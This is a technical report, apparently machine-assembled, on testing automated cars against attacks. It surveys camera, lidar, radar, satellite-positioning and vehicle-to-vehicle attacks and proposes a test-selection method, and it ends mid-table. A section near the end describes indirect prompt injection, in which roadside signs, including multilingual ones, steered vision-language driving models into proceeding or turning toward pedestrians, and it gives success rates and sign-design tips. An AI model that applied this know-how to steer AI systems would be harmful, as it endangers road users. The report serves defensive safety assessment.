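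The attacks in a test suite should suit the car's sensors as much as the function being tested. A suite written for cars with a camera and a lidar unit will include attacks that do not apply to a car with only cameras, and it may include too few attacks on the cameras. The laboratory can compare cars with different sensors by what happens in traffic, but it should not compare them by the percentage of attacks each one resisted.

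### Attacking the car on a track

VALU3S suggests attacks on cameras, lidar, radar, satellite navigation and the radio messages that cars exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. For each attack, the tester switches on the ADS, lets the car settle at a steady speed and starts the attack at a known moment. The run continues until the car has stopped, handed over control or driven on long enough that a reaction is unlikely. The 2021 paper mentions reduced functionality and fallback as reactions to record. The tester also records when there is no visible reaction, which may be the most dangerous result.

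Because the tester cannot read the car's internal signals, all the measurements come from added instruments. A satellite receiver and motion sensors measure the car's position, speed and acceleration. One camera films the brake lights and hazard lights, and another films the warnings to the person inside. These instruments need to share a clock with the attack equipment. Otherwise the tester will know that the car braked at 4 m/s² but not how long after the attack it began braking. Even then, the tester cannot tell how much of a 1.2-second delay the car spent detecting the attack, choosing a response or building up brake pressure. That does not matter for the traffic simulation, but it makes the fault harder to fix.

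The tester has to choose the attack's strength and duration. A light that blinds the camera completely gives a clear result, but the car's self-checks are likely to notice it. A weaker light that hides only distant objects may not trigger a fallback. It therefore makes sense to record results at several strengths, including the weakest one that has any effect.

Several things can spoil the recordings:

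- The safety driver takes over too early. The record then ends before the dangerous part, and the tester may count the run as a safe handover.
- The ADS does not switch on. Some features work only on mapped motorways, and the map may not include the test track. An independent laboratory may then need the maker's help, which makes the test less independent.
- An earlier attack affects a later one. If the car has stored a sensor fault, it may drive more cautiously for the rest of the day. Restarting the car and changing the order of the attacks helps to reveal this.
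- There is no unattacked run. A car may slow down at a certain point on the track because of a bend or a shadow, and the tester may then blame the attack.
- The tester keeps only the average. If car A's braking in the next part of this section varied from 3.5 to 4.5 m/s², its stopping distance would vary from 144 to 119 metres. With an obstacle 125 metres away, it would stop in time in some runs and crash in others.

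The number of repetitions depends on how much the reactions vary and how much statistical confidence the assessment needs.

### Putting the recorded reaction into traffic

Co-simulation means running linked simulators together. Here, one simulates the attacked car and the other simulates the traffic around it. *V&V methods for SCP evaluation of automated systems* (de la Vara, 2020), an early VALU3S survey, lists CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, as a candidate for simulating the traffic.

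The model of the attacked car is harder to obtain. The maker could run the car's own software in the simulator, but an outside laboratory has only its recordings. It can replay a recording so that the simulated car repeats the measured speeds and positions exactly, but this does not show what the car would do at another speed. The laboratory can instead reduce the recording to a few numbers, such as the delay, the braking rate and the sideways drift, and then vary the speed, assuming that the delay and the braking rate stay the same. A more ambitious model would also react to the simulated traffic, but it would need many more track runs, and without access to the software the laboratory would have to guess some of the model's rules.

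The laboratory also has to choose critical traffic scenarios, in which a small error by the car can cause a crash. Examples include a queue beyond a bend, a vehicle cutting in or another car close behind. Experts can list the obvious ones, and automated search can find more. The usual mistake is to select only scenarios with something ahead of the car. These reveal late braking but not the danger of unnecessary braking.

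### Two cars at 100 km/h

In this invented example, two cars of the same class drive along an empty track at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), and a bright light blinds their cameras. Car A continues unchanged for 1.2 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². Car B brakes immediately at 8 m/s². Both stop in their lane and switch on their hazard lights.

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is the braking rate. Car A needs 33 + 97 = 130 metres, while car B needs 48 metres. A tester who saw only these runs might conclude that both cars had reached a minimal risk condition and that car B was the safer one.

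Now place a broken-down lorry in the lane, 110 metres ahead of the car when the attack begins. Car B stops with 62 metres to spare. Car A hits the lorry at a speed of

√(v² − 2a(D − v × t)),

where D is the 110 metres to the lorry. The result is about 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h. If nobody had attacked car A, it would have started braking after 0.3 seconds at 6 m/s² and stopped in about 73 metres. So the attack caused the crash.

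In the next case, there is no lorry, and another car follows one second, or 28 metres, behind. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so the car needs 106 metres to stop. Behind car B it has only 76 metres, made up of the 28-metre gap and the 48 metres that car B covers while stopping. The following car hits car B after about 2.9 seconds, with a speed difference of roughly 53 km/h. Behind car A, the same driver has about 124 metres and stops in time.

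| | Lorry 110 metres ahead | Another car one second behind |
|---|---|---|
| Car A: waits 1.2 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | Hits the lorry at about 45 km/h | The other car stops in time |
| Car B: brakes at once at 8 m/s² | Stops 62 metres before the lorry | The other car hits it, with a speed difference of about 53 km/h |

Each reaction is dangerous in different traffic, which the laboratory could not have learned from the runs on the empty track. The ranking also depends on the traffic tested, since car B would come first if the laboratory tested only the lorry, and car A if it tested only the following car. To compare the two fairly, the laboratory has to use the same set of traffic scenarios for the whole feature class and fix that set before the tests.

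The same formulas can help find a remedy. The driver behind can stop in time only if the car in front brakes no harder than about 4.9 m/s². But after a delay of 1.2 seconds, a car must brake at 5.0 m/s² or more to avoid the lorry, so no constant braking rate is safe when there is both a lorry ahead and a driver behind. If the delay is 0.3 seconds, any rate from 3.8 to 4.9 m/s² avoids both crashes. For car A, reacting sooner would therefore help more than braking harder.

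### Evaluating coverage and the safety criterion

The safety criterion has to compare each result with what the car does when nobody attacks it. In the example, an unattacked car that braked at 6 m/s² for the lorry would also be hit by the car behind, with a speed difference of about 32 km/h. A collision alone therefore doesn't show that an attack made the outcome worse. A usable criterion might require that an attack cause no collision the unattacked car would have avoided, and raise the impact speed of any other collision by no more than 10 km/h. Cars A and B both fail the first part.

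Coverage is harder to define. Nobody knows how many attacks are possible, so "80% coverage" has no clear meaning. The tester can instead check for gaps, as with a threat library, using a grid with a row for each sensor and a column for each type of attack. The tester can also track how often an attack causes a new kind of reaction. If the last ten attacks caused no new kinds, the suite has probably found the common reactions, although a cleverer attacker could still find a rare one.

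The evaluation may show that the suite needs more tests. When an attack causes a new reaction, the tester looks for traffic in which that reaction would be dangerous. The tester can also start with a dangerous reaction and look for attacks that cause it. In the example, braking harder than 4.9 m/s² endangers a close follower, so the tester can look for attacks that make the car brake that hard. This is useful when a car seems to do well, because the first suite may have missed its weak point.

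VALU3S states that the method aims to build confidence and does not provide complete coverage. Likewise, testers can report that a car met the criterion for the listed attacks, strengths and traffic situations, but they should not report that it is secure.

### What the method still lacks

VALU3S identifies two limitations: nobody has proved that the simulation is valid, and no method exists for capturing post-attack behaviour in a form useful for co-simulation. Both affect the third step, which is supposed to save most of the work. A laboratory could attack a car and film the reaction today, but it would have to devise its own way of turning the film into a model and then show that the model's results are correct.

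Ferrari and Schlick (2021) list nine gaps in this method in another project report, *Identified gaps and limitations of the V&V methods listed in D3.1*. The method still needed a test suite, a measure of the suite's coverage, and a way to connect test tracks with the simulation. Much of the work could in principle be automated, but the equipment did not exist. The method also requires skills from several disciplines, and Ferrari and Schlick suggest that standard formats for exchanging data would make it easier to learn.

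Ferrari and Schlick make the more basic point that results are valid for real traffic only if the track resembles the road and the simulation resembles the track. At first, the researchers planned to compare only the simulation with the track. Even a perfect match between the two would not show whether the car reacts differently on a busy road, with worn markings and other drivers.

VALU3S also says that the method generates tests that "have been shown to be relevant" for a cybersecurity baseline, but its description gives no results to support this. The claim that co-simulation reduces the amount of testing is more plausible, because combining each attack with each traffic condition multiplies the number of tests. The size of the reduction depends on how often the car's reaction changes with the traffic, which needs to be measured on real cars.

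### Templates for connected features

A later paper by members of the same Swedish group, *Enhancing Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), fills some of these gaps with templates that help an assessor prepare before the maker has supplied much information. The researchers collected requirements from makers, suppliers and regulators, sorted them by the technology they depend on and had a panel of experts reduce them to a short list of properties to assess. For radio communication, the properties are coverage, delay, data rate and predictability. For positioning, they include accuracy and update frequency. For cybersecurity, the assessor checks for ways to prevent, detect and safely react to attacks.

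The templates improve the first two steps of the black-box method. They prompt the assessor to ask which technologies a feature relies on, and therefore what an attacker might disturb. They also identify moments to test: when the feature switches on or off, and when it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. An attack that prevents this manoeuvre is especially serious because the car may have no other protection left.

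The paper applies the templates to a plan for an uncrewed delivery truck in Gothenburg. The truck would drive below 15 km/h in daylight, with a remote operator to assist it over a 5G link. A virtual fence based on satellite positioning would keep it on its route. The position had to be accurate to within a metre and updated more than once a second. The templates, together with scenarios such as switching on and stopping safely, led to 19 test scenarios.

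The researchers then measured the mobile network along the route, carrying a handheld terminal for one lap and driving it in a car for four more. They sent data at a target rate of 20 megabits per second on the first two laps and 50 on the rest. The measurements show where the link is weak, which is useful to both an operator and an attacker. But they did not attack the link or record how a truck reacted. The templates also give no specific guidance for much of object detection, so a team that tests perception needs another source for its attacks. A panel chose the properties, and a different panel might choose others.

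### Allocating tests between simulation and track

A laboratory also has to decide which tests belong in simulation and which on a track. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, turn this decision into a comparison that a computer can make. They start with a machine-readable description of the ODD, with 300 adjustable entries for things such as the type of road, the weather and the position of the sun. To this they add four ratings, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

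- how well the test environment protects people from harm
- how complex a test it can handle
- how closely it reproduces real conditions
- how closely the system under test matches the product that will go on sale.

The tester describes what the test needs and what the environment offers, and the software compares the two descriptions entry by entry. Text entries must match, and a number the test requires must be no higher than the number available. If any entry fails, the tester has to run the test in another environment.

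In the demonstration, a truck reverses to a loading dock while a fixed camera monitors the area behind it for people. Low sun can dazzle the camera. CARLA can set the sun's position but does not reproduce glare in a real lens well enough, so the researchers lowered CARLA's rating for the system under test from 2 to 1 when the sun was no more than 10 degrees above the horizon and within a certain range of directions. The software then rejected CARLA for the glare test and accepted a rig with physical hardware and a scale-model truck.

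For the two cars at 100 km/h, the scheme supports testing the attack separately from the traffic. Recording how a car reacts to a blinding light requires the real camera and the real car, both rated 3, but little protection on an empty track. CARLA does not meet these requirements, so this test goes to the track. Testing a crash with a following car requires the highest protection, which a track with human drivers cannot provide, so that test goes to simulation.

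The comparison is only as reliable as the ratings. Someone has to decide that a simulator deserves a 2, which again raises the question of whether the simulation is valid. The scheme makes that judgement visible, so an outside assessor can challenge it, but it doesn't provide evidence for it. Skoglund and colleagues call the scheme a proof of concept. One limitation is that the software checks numbers in one direction only, so it copes poorly with ranges such as temperature, where both the lowest and highest values matter.

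### How well simulation and physical tests agreed

SUNRISE, another European project, developed a scenario-based framework for assessing the safety of automated vehicles. *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues, 2025) applies a reduced version of it to a reversing truck. Of the group's published work, this paper comes closest to testing the link between simulation and physical trials.

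The researchers wrote their own software for reversing a truck with a semi-trailer and ran it both in CARLA and on a 1:14 scale model. They based the range of starting positions on parking manoeuvres recorded with a full-size truck. Then they compared how accurately the simulated truck and the scale model docked from the same starting position, using 50 simulated runs and ten physical ones.

The average sideways error was 20 centimetres in the simulation and 1.8 centimetres for the model. Scaled up 14 times, the model's error is 25 centimetres, close to the simulated result. But the error varied far more between runs of the model, over a range of 4.3 centimetres, or 60 centimetres at full size, compared with 3 centimetres in the simulation. Some of the extra variation came from the experiment itself, because the researchers positioned the trailer by hand and each centimetre of error in the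 satellite position counts as 14 centimetres at full size. Even so, a simulation can get the average right and still vary far too little between runs, which matters because a safety assessment depends heavily on the unusual runs.

A second test varied the starting position, with 200 simulated runs and 17 physical ones. The truck usually stayed close to its planned path, but strayed most just after starting and again at a turn. The simulation and the model both showed these two peaks in deviation, but the second peak differed in size. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the simulation needs further adjustment. In some runs the truck left the safety zone around the path, which they attribute to inaccurate positioning.

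For attack testing, the result is encouraging about the general shape of a movement, but less so about its exact size. The conditions were also much easier, since the truck reversed at low speed in a closed area, whereas an attack test might involve a blinded car at 100 km/h. The researchers had written the software, so they could run the same code in simulation and on the truck. A black-box laboratory would have to simulate a model inferred from recordings, which adds another source of error. The laboratory can check for this error by using the model to predict the result of a new track run before carrying it out.

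The SUNRISE demonstration included no attacks. The paper describing it says that a full safety argument would also have to consider cybersecurity, and security-informed safety in particular.

### Applications so far

Nobody appears to have published an account of carrying out all four steps on a vehicle. When VALU3S first described the method in 2020, de la Vara linked it to three of the project's test scenarios. These concerned data links under varying conditions, during disturbances and while a vehicle switches between routers. None involved a deceived camera. *Final Detailed Description of Improved Process Workflows* (Bauer, 2022) sets out the 42 workflows that the project finished with for its case studies, and none of them has this method's name. Skoglund's licentiate thesis, *Towards an assessment of safety and security interplay in automated driving systems* (2022), still presents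 the method as a proposal.

*On the evaluation of the impact of jamming attacks* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, proposes a reference model for comparing how well connected vehicles withstand attacks on their radio links, such as delayed or blocked messages. The model is separate from the four-step procedure, but it could help with the radio attacks in the second step.

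A laboratory that says it has followed the four steps has therefore had to fill the gaps itself. An assessor should ask to see the format in which it recorded the reactions, its evidence that the simulation predicts track results, and its rule for deciding that the suite was large enough. A fuller version of the method is most likely to be in *An Integrated Framework for the Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, which is listed among Martin Skoglund's publications on his staff page at RISE, a Swedish research institute.

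## Choosing the attacks: sensors, road signs and printed text

A laboratory attacking a car on a test track needs a list of attacks that suit the car's sensors. One way to make the list is to identify the physical routes an outsider could use to reach each sensor. The route determines how close the attacker has to get, whether the car's self-checks are likely to detect the attack, and what the car will probably do next.

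Published success rates are a poor guide for choosing attacks. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2026) reviews 48 studies and 20 types of attack on the sensors of automated cars, and finds that testing in real conditions is limited. Some researchers count pictures, while others count video frames or complete runs. Their target may be a car on sale, a research vehicle, a small robot or a stored set of images. A rate also means little until the tester compares it with how often the same failure happens without an attack. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of frames under attack and in 28% without one, the attack has had almost no effect.

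### Cameras: altered surfaces, pictures and light

A camera records the light that arrives from each direction. It does not measure what an object is made of or, with a single lens, how far away the object is. The neural network infers both from patterns it learned in training, so a printed surface can show the pattern of an object that isn't there.

Early demonstrations used stickers on stop signs, false lane markings (in 2019) and figures projected onto the road, sometimes for only a split second. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) points out that the projector attacks worked only at night. The systems that these attacks fooled are years out of date, so a laboratory can use the attacks as ideas for tests but not as evidence about a current car.

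An attacker can alter a sign or place a patch in a few minutes at the roadside, without touching the car. The car will probably then adopt the wrong speed or drive past a stop sign without warning the person inside. UC Irvine (2025) reports that cheap attacks of this kind kept some vehicles' software from detecting real signs and made other software detect signs that did not exist.

*PHANTOM* describes an attack that uses an anamorphic picture, which looks distorted from most angles but solid from one point. The picture lies flat on the road and looks like a car from the height of an approaching vehicle's camera. Shuvo and Hossain tested the attack only in the CARLA simulator, on four standard object detectors. They designed the picture using a fifth detector, without access to the other four.

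The illusion began to work at about 10 metres, and at some distance between 6 and 9 metres it fooled each detector in every frame sampled. From 3 to 9 metres, it succeeded on average in 71% of frames with the most susceptible detector and 27% with the least. Rain lowered the most susceptible detector's figure from 71% to 56%.

Those figures measure detections, and a car's response to them is less certain. At 48 km/h, a vehicle covers the last 8 metres in 0.6 seconds. If its brakes take 0.3 seconds to apply and then slow it at 8 m/s², it loses only about 10 km/h before it reaches the picture. A following driver would be in little danger unless the software kept the car in memory after losing the detection and continued braking. Shuvo and Hossain expect emergency braking and a risk of rear-end collisions, which a track test could check. A vehicle that checks its camera against lidar might not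 react at all, because the lidar would detect a flat road.

Light attacks corrupt the image at the sensor, before any software processes it. A strong light saturates part of the sensor and hides the detail around it. Many car cameras have high dynamic range, merging several pictures of different brightness to cope with a bright sky and a dark road at once. *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026) describes how American and German researchers used pulsing light to make such cameras produce dark, overexposed or distorted images. Their targets included a phone, road cameras and autonomous cars.

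An attacker shining a light at the car's cameras needs a clear line of sight but can stand well away from the car. If the car's self-checks detect the light, the car may slow down, hand over control or stop. Otherwise it may brake late. The tester should keep recording after the light goes off, because some cameras adjust to recent images and may take minutes to recover.

### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

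Some vehicles measure distance with two cameras mounted side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. Nearby points shift more:

distance = k / shift,

where k depends only on the cameras. Stripes cause trouble because each one looks like its neighbours, and the software may match a stripe in the left picture with the wrong one in the right. Say that the rear door of a lorry has a true shift of 10 pixels, which corresponds to 30 metres. If the software settles on 15 pixels, it places the door at 20 metres, and if it settles on 6, at 50 metres.

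Sara Rampazzi's team in Florida studied this weakness with two Japanese universities and found it in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a reaction such as braking, and even a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. The team used both simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site, but the university's account omits success rates, speeds and whether the vehicle was a production model.

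To use this attack, someone has to put a pattern on a surface the car can see, such as the back of another vehicle. The car will probably brake unnecessarily if the surface seems closer than it is, and brake late if it seems farther away. Braking late is worse for the car's own passengers, and the published driving example does not cover it.

Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same mistake without an attacker. A laboratory can therefore share the results with the safety team as a triggering condition under ISO 21448. The Florida researchers also built defences that change how the software handles repeated patterns, which a maker can try if its car fails.

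The laboratory should test with a real surface, not only edited images. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that simply repeating a texture worked poorly once they made the pattern physically. The laboratory should also vary the surface's distance from the car, since the shift between the stereo camera's two pictures changes as the car approaches.

### Lidar: false points and missing objects

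A lidar unit cannot reliably distinguish its own echoes from other pulses of the same wavelength. An attacker with a stronger laser can therefore add points where there is nothing, or overwrite the echoes from a real object so that it disappears from the scan. Adding a convincing object is harder, because the attacker has to know where the unit is scanning at each instant, and many newer units vary their timing at random. Some also give their pulses a "fingerprint" that helps identify their echoes.

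Earlier researchers had attacked lidar units in laboratories, or on vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, from up to 15 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) targeted a lidar unit on the roof of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away. They ran the tests on a private road, with a person standing beside the lane as the pedestrian.

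At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in 96% of measurements when the car was 20 to 30 metres away, and in all of them from 30 to 70 metres. Without the attack, the detector always found him between 10 and 40 metres. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. If the pedestrian reappeared at that distance and the car took half a second to respond, it would hit him at about 39 km/h.

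A second attack, used against a unit with fingerprinted pulses, requires some knowledge of how the unit scans. At 60 km/h, it made the detector miss the pedestrian in every measurement beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed him in half the measurements, but it found him only 49% of the time at that range even with no attack, so the attack made no visible difference there. The effect is clear only at longer range, particularly beyond 50 metres, where the detector never missed him without the attack.

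In these fast runs the car was not driving itself, so failing to detect a pedestrian could not change its speed. To see an effect on driving, the researchers used a development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system used in research. At 5 km/h with no attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there until the attack ended. The evidence therefore does not cover automated control above 15 km/h or any production car.

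Electromagnetic interference can also disturb a lidar unit, by acting on its electronics instead of its optics. Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2025) describes an attack of this type on five commercial units. Researchers added points, removed points and switched a unit off, and they also tried the attack in moving scenarios. Plausible but false points may not trigger the fallback that a switched-off unit should trigger.

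*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) treats flat mirrors as a cheap way to add or hide objects in lidar data without power or electronics. Lidar software calculates positions as if each pulse travels out and back in a straight line, so a pulse redirected by a mirror makes an object appear in the wrong place, and a surface that sends the pulse elsewhere may not appear at all. A mirror is easy to bring to the roadside, but its effect changes as the car moves and the angle shifts.

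### Tape and film on the sensor

An attacker who can touch a parked car can tamper with its sensors and doesn't have to aim at them while the car is moving. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes the perspective-shift attack, in which an attacker puts tape over a lidar unit or a camera. Both are within reach on the outside of the car, and few owners check them. Marco Calipari and five colleagues presented the attack at VehicleSec 2026, a USENIX symposium on vehicle security, and won a best paper award. Calipari's staff page at the Technical University of Munich, *M.Sc. Marco Calipari*, lists it among his publications.

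The attack's name suggests that the covering changes the direction from which light seems to come. A shift of 3 degrees would make an object 50 metres away appear 2.6 metres to one side, which is most of the width of a lane. A car ahead could then appear to be in the next lane, which might lead to a collision, or a parked car could appear to be in the way, which might lead to needless braking or steering.

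Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026), reporting on the Munich research, warns that an inconspicuous film on the sensors can cause serious accidents. Neither Elektronikpraxis nor Laskov gives a success rate or the type of vehicle tested, so a laboratory would have to measure the effect itself.

The attack is still worth including in a test suite because it may get past the usual checks. A clear film that shifts the picture without blurring it could pass both camera checks the TIGARS analysts recommended. Comparing the camera with the lidar would reveal a mismatch if an attacker covered only one of them, but might not if the attacker shifted the output of both in the same direction.

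### Radar and ultrasound

Radar is vulnerable to the same two types of attack as lidar. A radio transmitter can imitate an echo, creating a false object at a chosen distance and speed, or send noise that drowns out the weak echo from a pedestrian. The attacker needs specialised radio equipment and a position within the radar's field of view. A false vehicle close ahead would probably make the car brake. Noise may make the car miss a real object or report a radar fault, depending on how well it monitors the signal.

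Ultrasonic sensors measure distances of up to a few metres by timing echoes, and are used mostly for parking. An attacker can send false pulses or cover an obstacle with material that absorbs sound. The attacker has to be close by, and the car is usually moving slowly, so these attacks matter more for an automated parking feature than for a motorway one. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, recommends a survey by Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone of attacks on both types of sensor. The survey is a useful starting point for a team choosing specific tests.

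Adding radar to a camera does not guarantee protection against an attack on the camera. A poster, *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks*, tests five algorithms that combine the two. Performance fell consistently as the researchers increased the blur in the camera's picture. These results are preliminary and apply to the algorithms rather than to cars.

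An attacker can also try to make two sensors agree on the same false reading. If this succeeds, the second sensor adds almost no protection. *SoK* includes a simulation of such an attack, which combines infrared light with lidar spoofing. The attack demands more of the attacker than deceiving one sensor, and the evidence for it is a proof of concept in simulation.

### Satellite positioning and messages between vehicles

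Signals from navigation satellites are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. If the transmitter sends imitation signals, the receiver computes a false position. The car can easily reject a sudden jump in position, because its wheel and motion sensors show that it has not moved that far, but a gradual drift is harder to reject.

*The Ghost Navigator* (2025) examines such attacks on systems that combine satellite positioning with other sensors, and argues that earlier studies overlooked the effect of the vehicle's own motion. Testers should therefore include bends, braking and other changes of speed, as well as straight runs at constant speed.

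If a car's estimated position is half a metre to the left of its true position, the car may steer right to compensate and could leave its lane without reporting a fault. It might also switch on a feature outside its ODD because the map shows a motorway at the false position. Transmitting false satellite signals in the open is illegal in most countries and could mislead other road users or aircraft, so the laboratory needs a shielded hall or official permission.

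Most systems digitally sign messages between vehicles, so an outsider can jam them or replay old ones but normally needs valid credentials to send a new false message. The danger is greatest with shared perception, in which cars exchange what their sensors have detected to cover areas hidden from any one car. *From Threat to Trust* presents an attack on research models for this task that removed objects from the combined picture in 99% of cases, with very small changes to the data. The attacker takes part in the exchange and needs no knowledge of the other vehicles except the victim. The paper also proposes a defence and reports about 95% success against targeted attacks.

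A valid signature does not prevent a legitimate car from sending a mistaken warning. In a second simulation by Shuvo and Hossain, vehicles fooled by the picture on the road sent emergency warnings to others. The extra network traffic delayed other safety messages. The peak age of information, meaning how old a vehicle's latest data become before an update arrives, rose by 68% to 89%. A laboratory could therefore attack one car's camera and record how a second car responds to the warning.

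### Text read by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some experimental driving systems ask such a model about the camera images and use its answer to choose an action. The model cannot reliably distinguish text that describes the scene from text that gives it an instruction, so it can follow the words on a roadside sign as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

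DriveLM, a research system, gives a model the pictures from six cameras and asks it a series of questions, ending with what the vehicle should do. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) added a sign to the scene and obtained the command they wanted in 81.8% of trials. In one example, pedestrians are crossing in front of a stationary vehicle, and the sign changed the model's output from braking to turning left, towards people on the crossing.

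The 81.8% comes from single decisions about stored pictures. The model was GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, and the pictures came from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The researchers inserted the sign digitally and no vehicle moved. Their results on new pictures, which they had not used to design the signs, are more informative because a real attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will see:

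| Model answering DriveLM's questions | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| InternVL, an open-weight model | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The effect is clear for GPT-4o. InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without the sign, so adding the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. Its rates with and without the sign each varied by about 15 points either way.

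Burbano and colleagues tested printed signs against a small robot car when another robot was blocking its path, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o decided to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the other robot, 92.5% with the sign off to the side and 4% with no sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54%, 42% and 17%. In one explanation, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision but that the sign meant it was safe.

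The wording of a sign usually mattered more than its colours, although good colours improved the results further. When the aim was to make DriveLM proceed, plain black-and-white signs worked in 66% of trials with GPT-4o, against 84% for signs from the full automated search, so plain signs are a reasonable first test. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders may not understand them.

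In a drone-landing task, signs tailored to individual pictures succeeded 84% of the time on those pictures but only 48% of the time on new ones. Signs designed for several pictures at once succeeded about 71% of the time on new ones. These signs are more relevant on the road, because a moving car sees a sign from a constantly changing angle. In a closed-loop simulation of the drone task, the drone landed on the wrong roof in 92% of runs.

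An attacker needs to put a sign in the camera's view but does not need to touch the vehicle. Burbano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could query the model in advance and knew the instructions the system gives it. A laboratory testing a real car may have neither advantage, so a better-informed attacker might succeed even if the laboratory's signs have no effect.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one could behave differently. It would not necessarily be safer, because Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater susceptibility on new pictures to its better reading of text. A maker cannot have the car ignore all text, because the car has to obey the signs that roadworks staff use to direct traffic. The test suite therefore needs genuine instructions as well as false ones.

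None of these experiments involved a production car. The laboratory should ask the maker whether a vision-language model influences the driving. If the maker will not say, the laboratory can do a few runs with plain signs, which take little effort. If an attack worked, the car would probably move off or turn without triggering a fallback, since the model would detect no fault.

### Selecting attacks for a suite

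A laboratory can rarely test every attack, so it has to rank them. It can use the factors in ISO/SAE 21434 to rate how feasible each attack is for the attacker. This rating is separate from how difficult the attack is for the laboratory to test. For example, legal restrictions may make satellite spoofing awkward to test, but they won't stop a criminal from using it.

The tester rates the safety consequence by severity and controllability in the worst plausible traffic, leaving out exposure. An attack that makes the vehicle slow gently on an empty road may still rank high if the same reaction would be deadly in front of a lorry.

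Repeatability affects how many runs the laboratory needs. If an attack works in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no effect in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that works 30% of the time would be missed in 17% of five-run tests but only 3% of ten-run tests. Attacks that depend on an exact angle or on timing within the camera's cycle need more runs than a film that stays on the lens.

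Some attacks may be too dangerous to staff to test exactly as an attacker would carry them out. Sato and colleagues rented a private road for their exclusive use and kept the pedestrian two metres outside the lane. They limited the collision test to 5 km/h and used an inflatable car. A laboratory could also replace the pedestrian with a dummy. Infrared lasers need particular care because the beam is invisible. A bright visible light can dazzle the safety driver as well as the camera.

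The suite should cover every sensor the driving function depends on, and include both attacks likely to cause unnecessary braking and attacks likely to prevent necessary braking. For a Level 3 motorway car with one camera and one radar, a sensible first selection would be a false speed-limit sign, a bright light at several strengths, a film over the camera and a false radar echo. Stereo patterns and lidar attacks do not apply to that car. Ultrasound attacks can be tested later, because ultrasound has little influence at 120 km/h.

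The ratings below are judgements for a first selection, and a laboratory should revise them for the car and the site.

| Attack | Feasibility for an attacker | Likely safety consequence | Repeatability | Danger to test staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or altered road sign | High: brief roadside access | Wrong speed, missed stop or hard braking | High for a plain false sign, lower for a subtle alteration | Low on an empty track |
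| Anamorphic picture on the road | Medium: access to the road surface | Brief, unnecessary braking | Medium: depends on camera height and distance | Low |
| Bright or pulsing light | High: line of sight | Late braking, handover or a stop | Medium: depends on aim and daylight | Medium: can dazzle the safety driver |
| Repeated pattern (stereo cameras only) | Medium: a surface in the car's view | Unnecessary or late braking | Unknown until measured | Low with a soft target |
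| Laser that hides objects from lidar | Low: expertise and special equipment | Collision at speed | High at long range, lower close up | High: invisible beam, and a car that misses obstacles |
| Laser that adds objects to lidar | Low: needs the scan timing | Hard braking or a blocked road | Medium: mainly older units | High: invisible beam and sudden stops |
| Mirror beside the road | Medium: cheap, but the angle matters | Unnecessary braking or a missed object | Low to medium | Medium: stray reflections and a car that may miss obstacles |
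| Film or tape on a sensor | Medium: contact with a parked car | Wrong position for everything in view | High: stays in place | Medium: the error lasts for the whole run |
| False radar echo or noise | Low: special radio equipment | Unnecessary braking or a missed object | Medium | Medium: sudden braking |
| False ultrasonic echo | Medium: must be very close | Low-speed collision or refusal to park | Medium | Low at parking speed |
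| False satellite position | Medium: special equipment, illegal in most countries | Leaving the lane or driving outside the ODD | Medium: depends on the car's motion | Medium: the car may leave its path |
| False data in shared perception | Very low: valid credentials | Missed object or unnecessary braking | High in research models | Low if no one is in the car's path |
| Printed command (vision-language models only) | High for a plain sign | Moving off or turning into people | Depends strongly on the model | Medium: the car may move unexpectedly |

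## Searching for weaknesses through inputs and outputs alone

A test suite may require an altered road sign without specifying the alteration. There are a vast number of possible stickers, and most have no effect. To find a harmful one, the tester changes the input, observes the output and uses the result to choose the next change. Each trial is a query. The query budget limits the number of trials, and the perturbation budget limits how much the tester may change the input.

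The choice of method depends mainly on what the tester can observe.

| Method | What the tester must observe | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a substitute model | Whether the finished attack works on the target, plus the target's labels if they are used to train the substitute | The work on the substitute and very few queries, or more if the target labels the training pictures | The target relies on different features |
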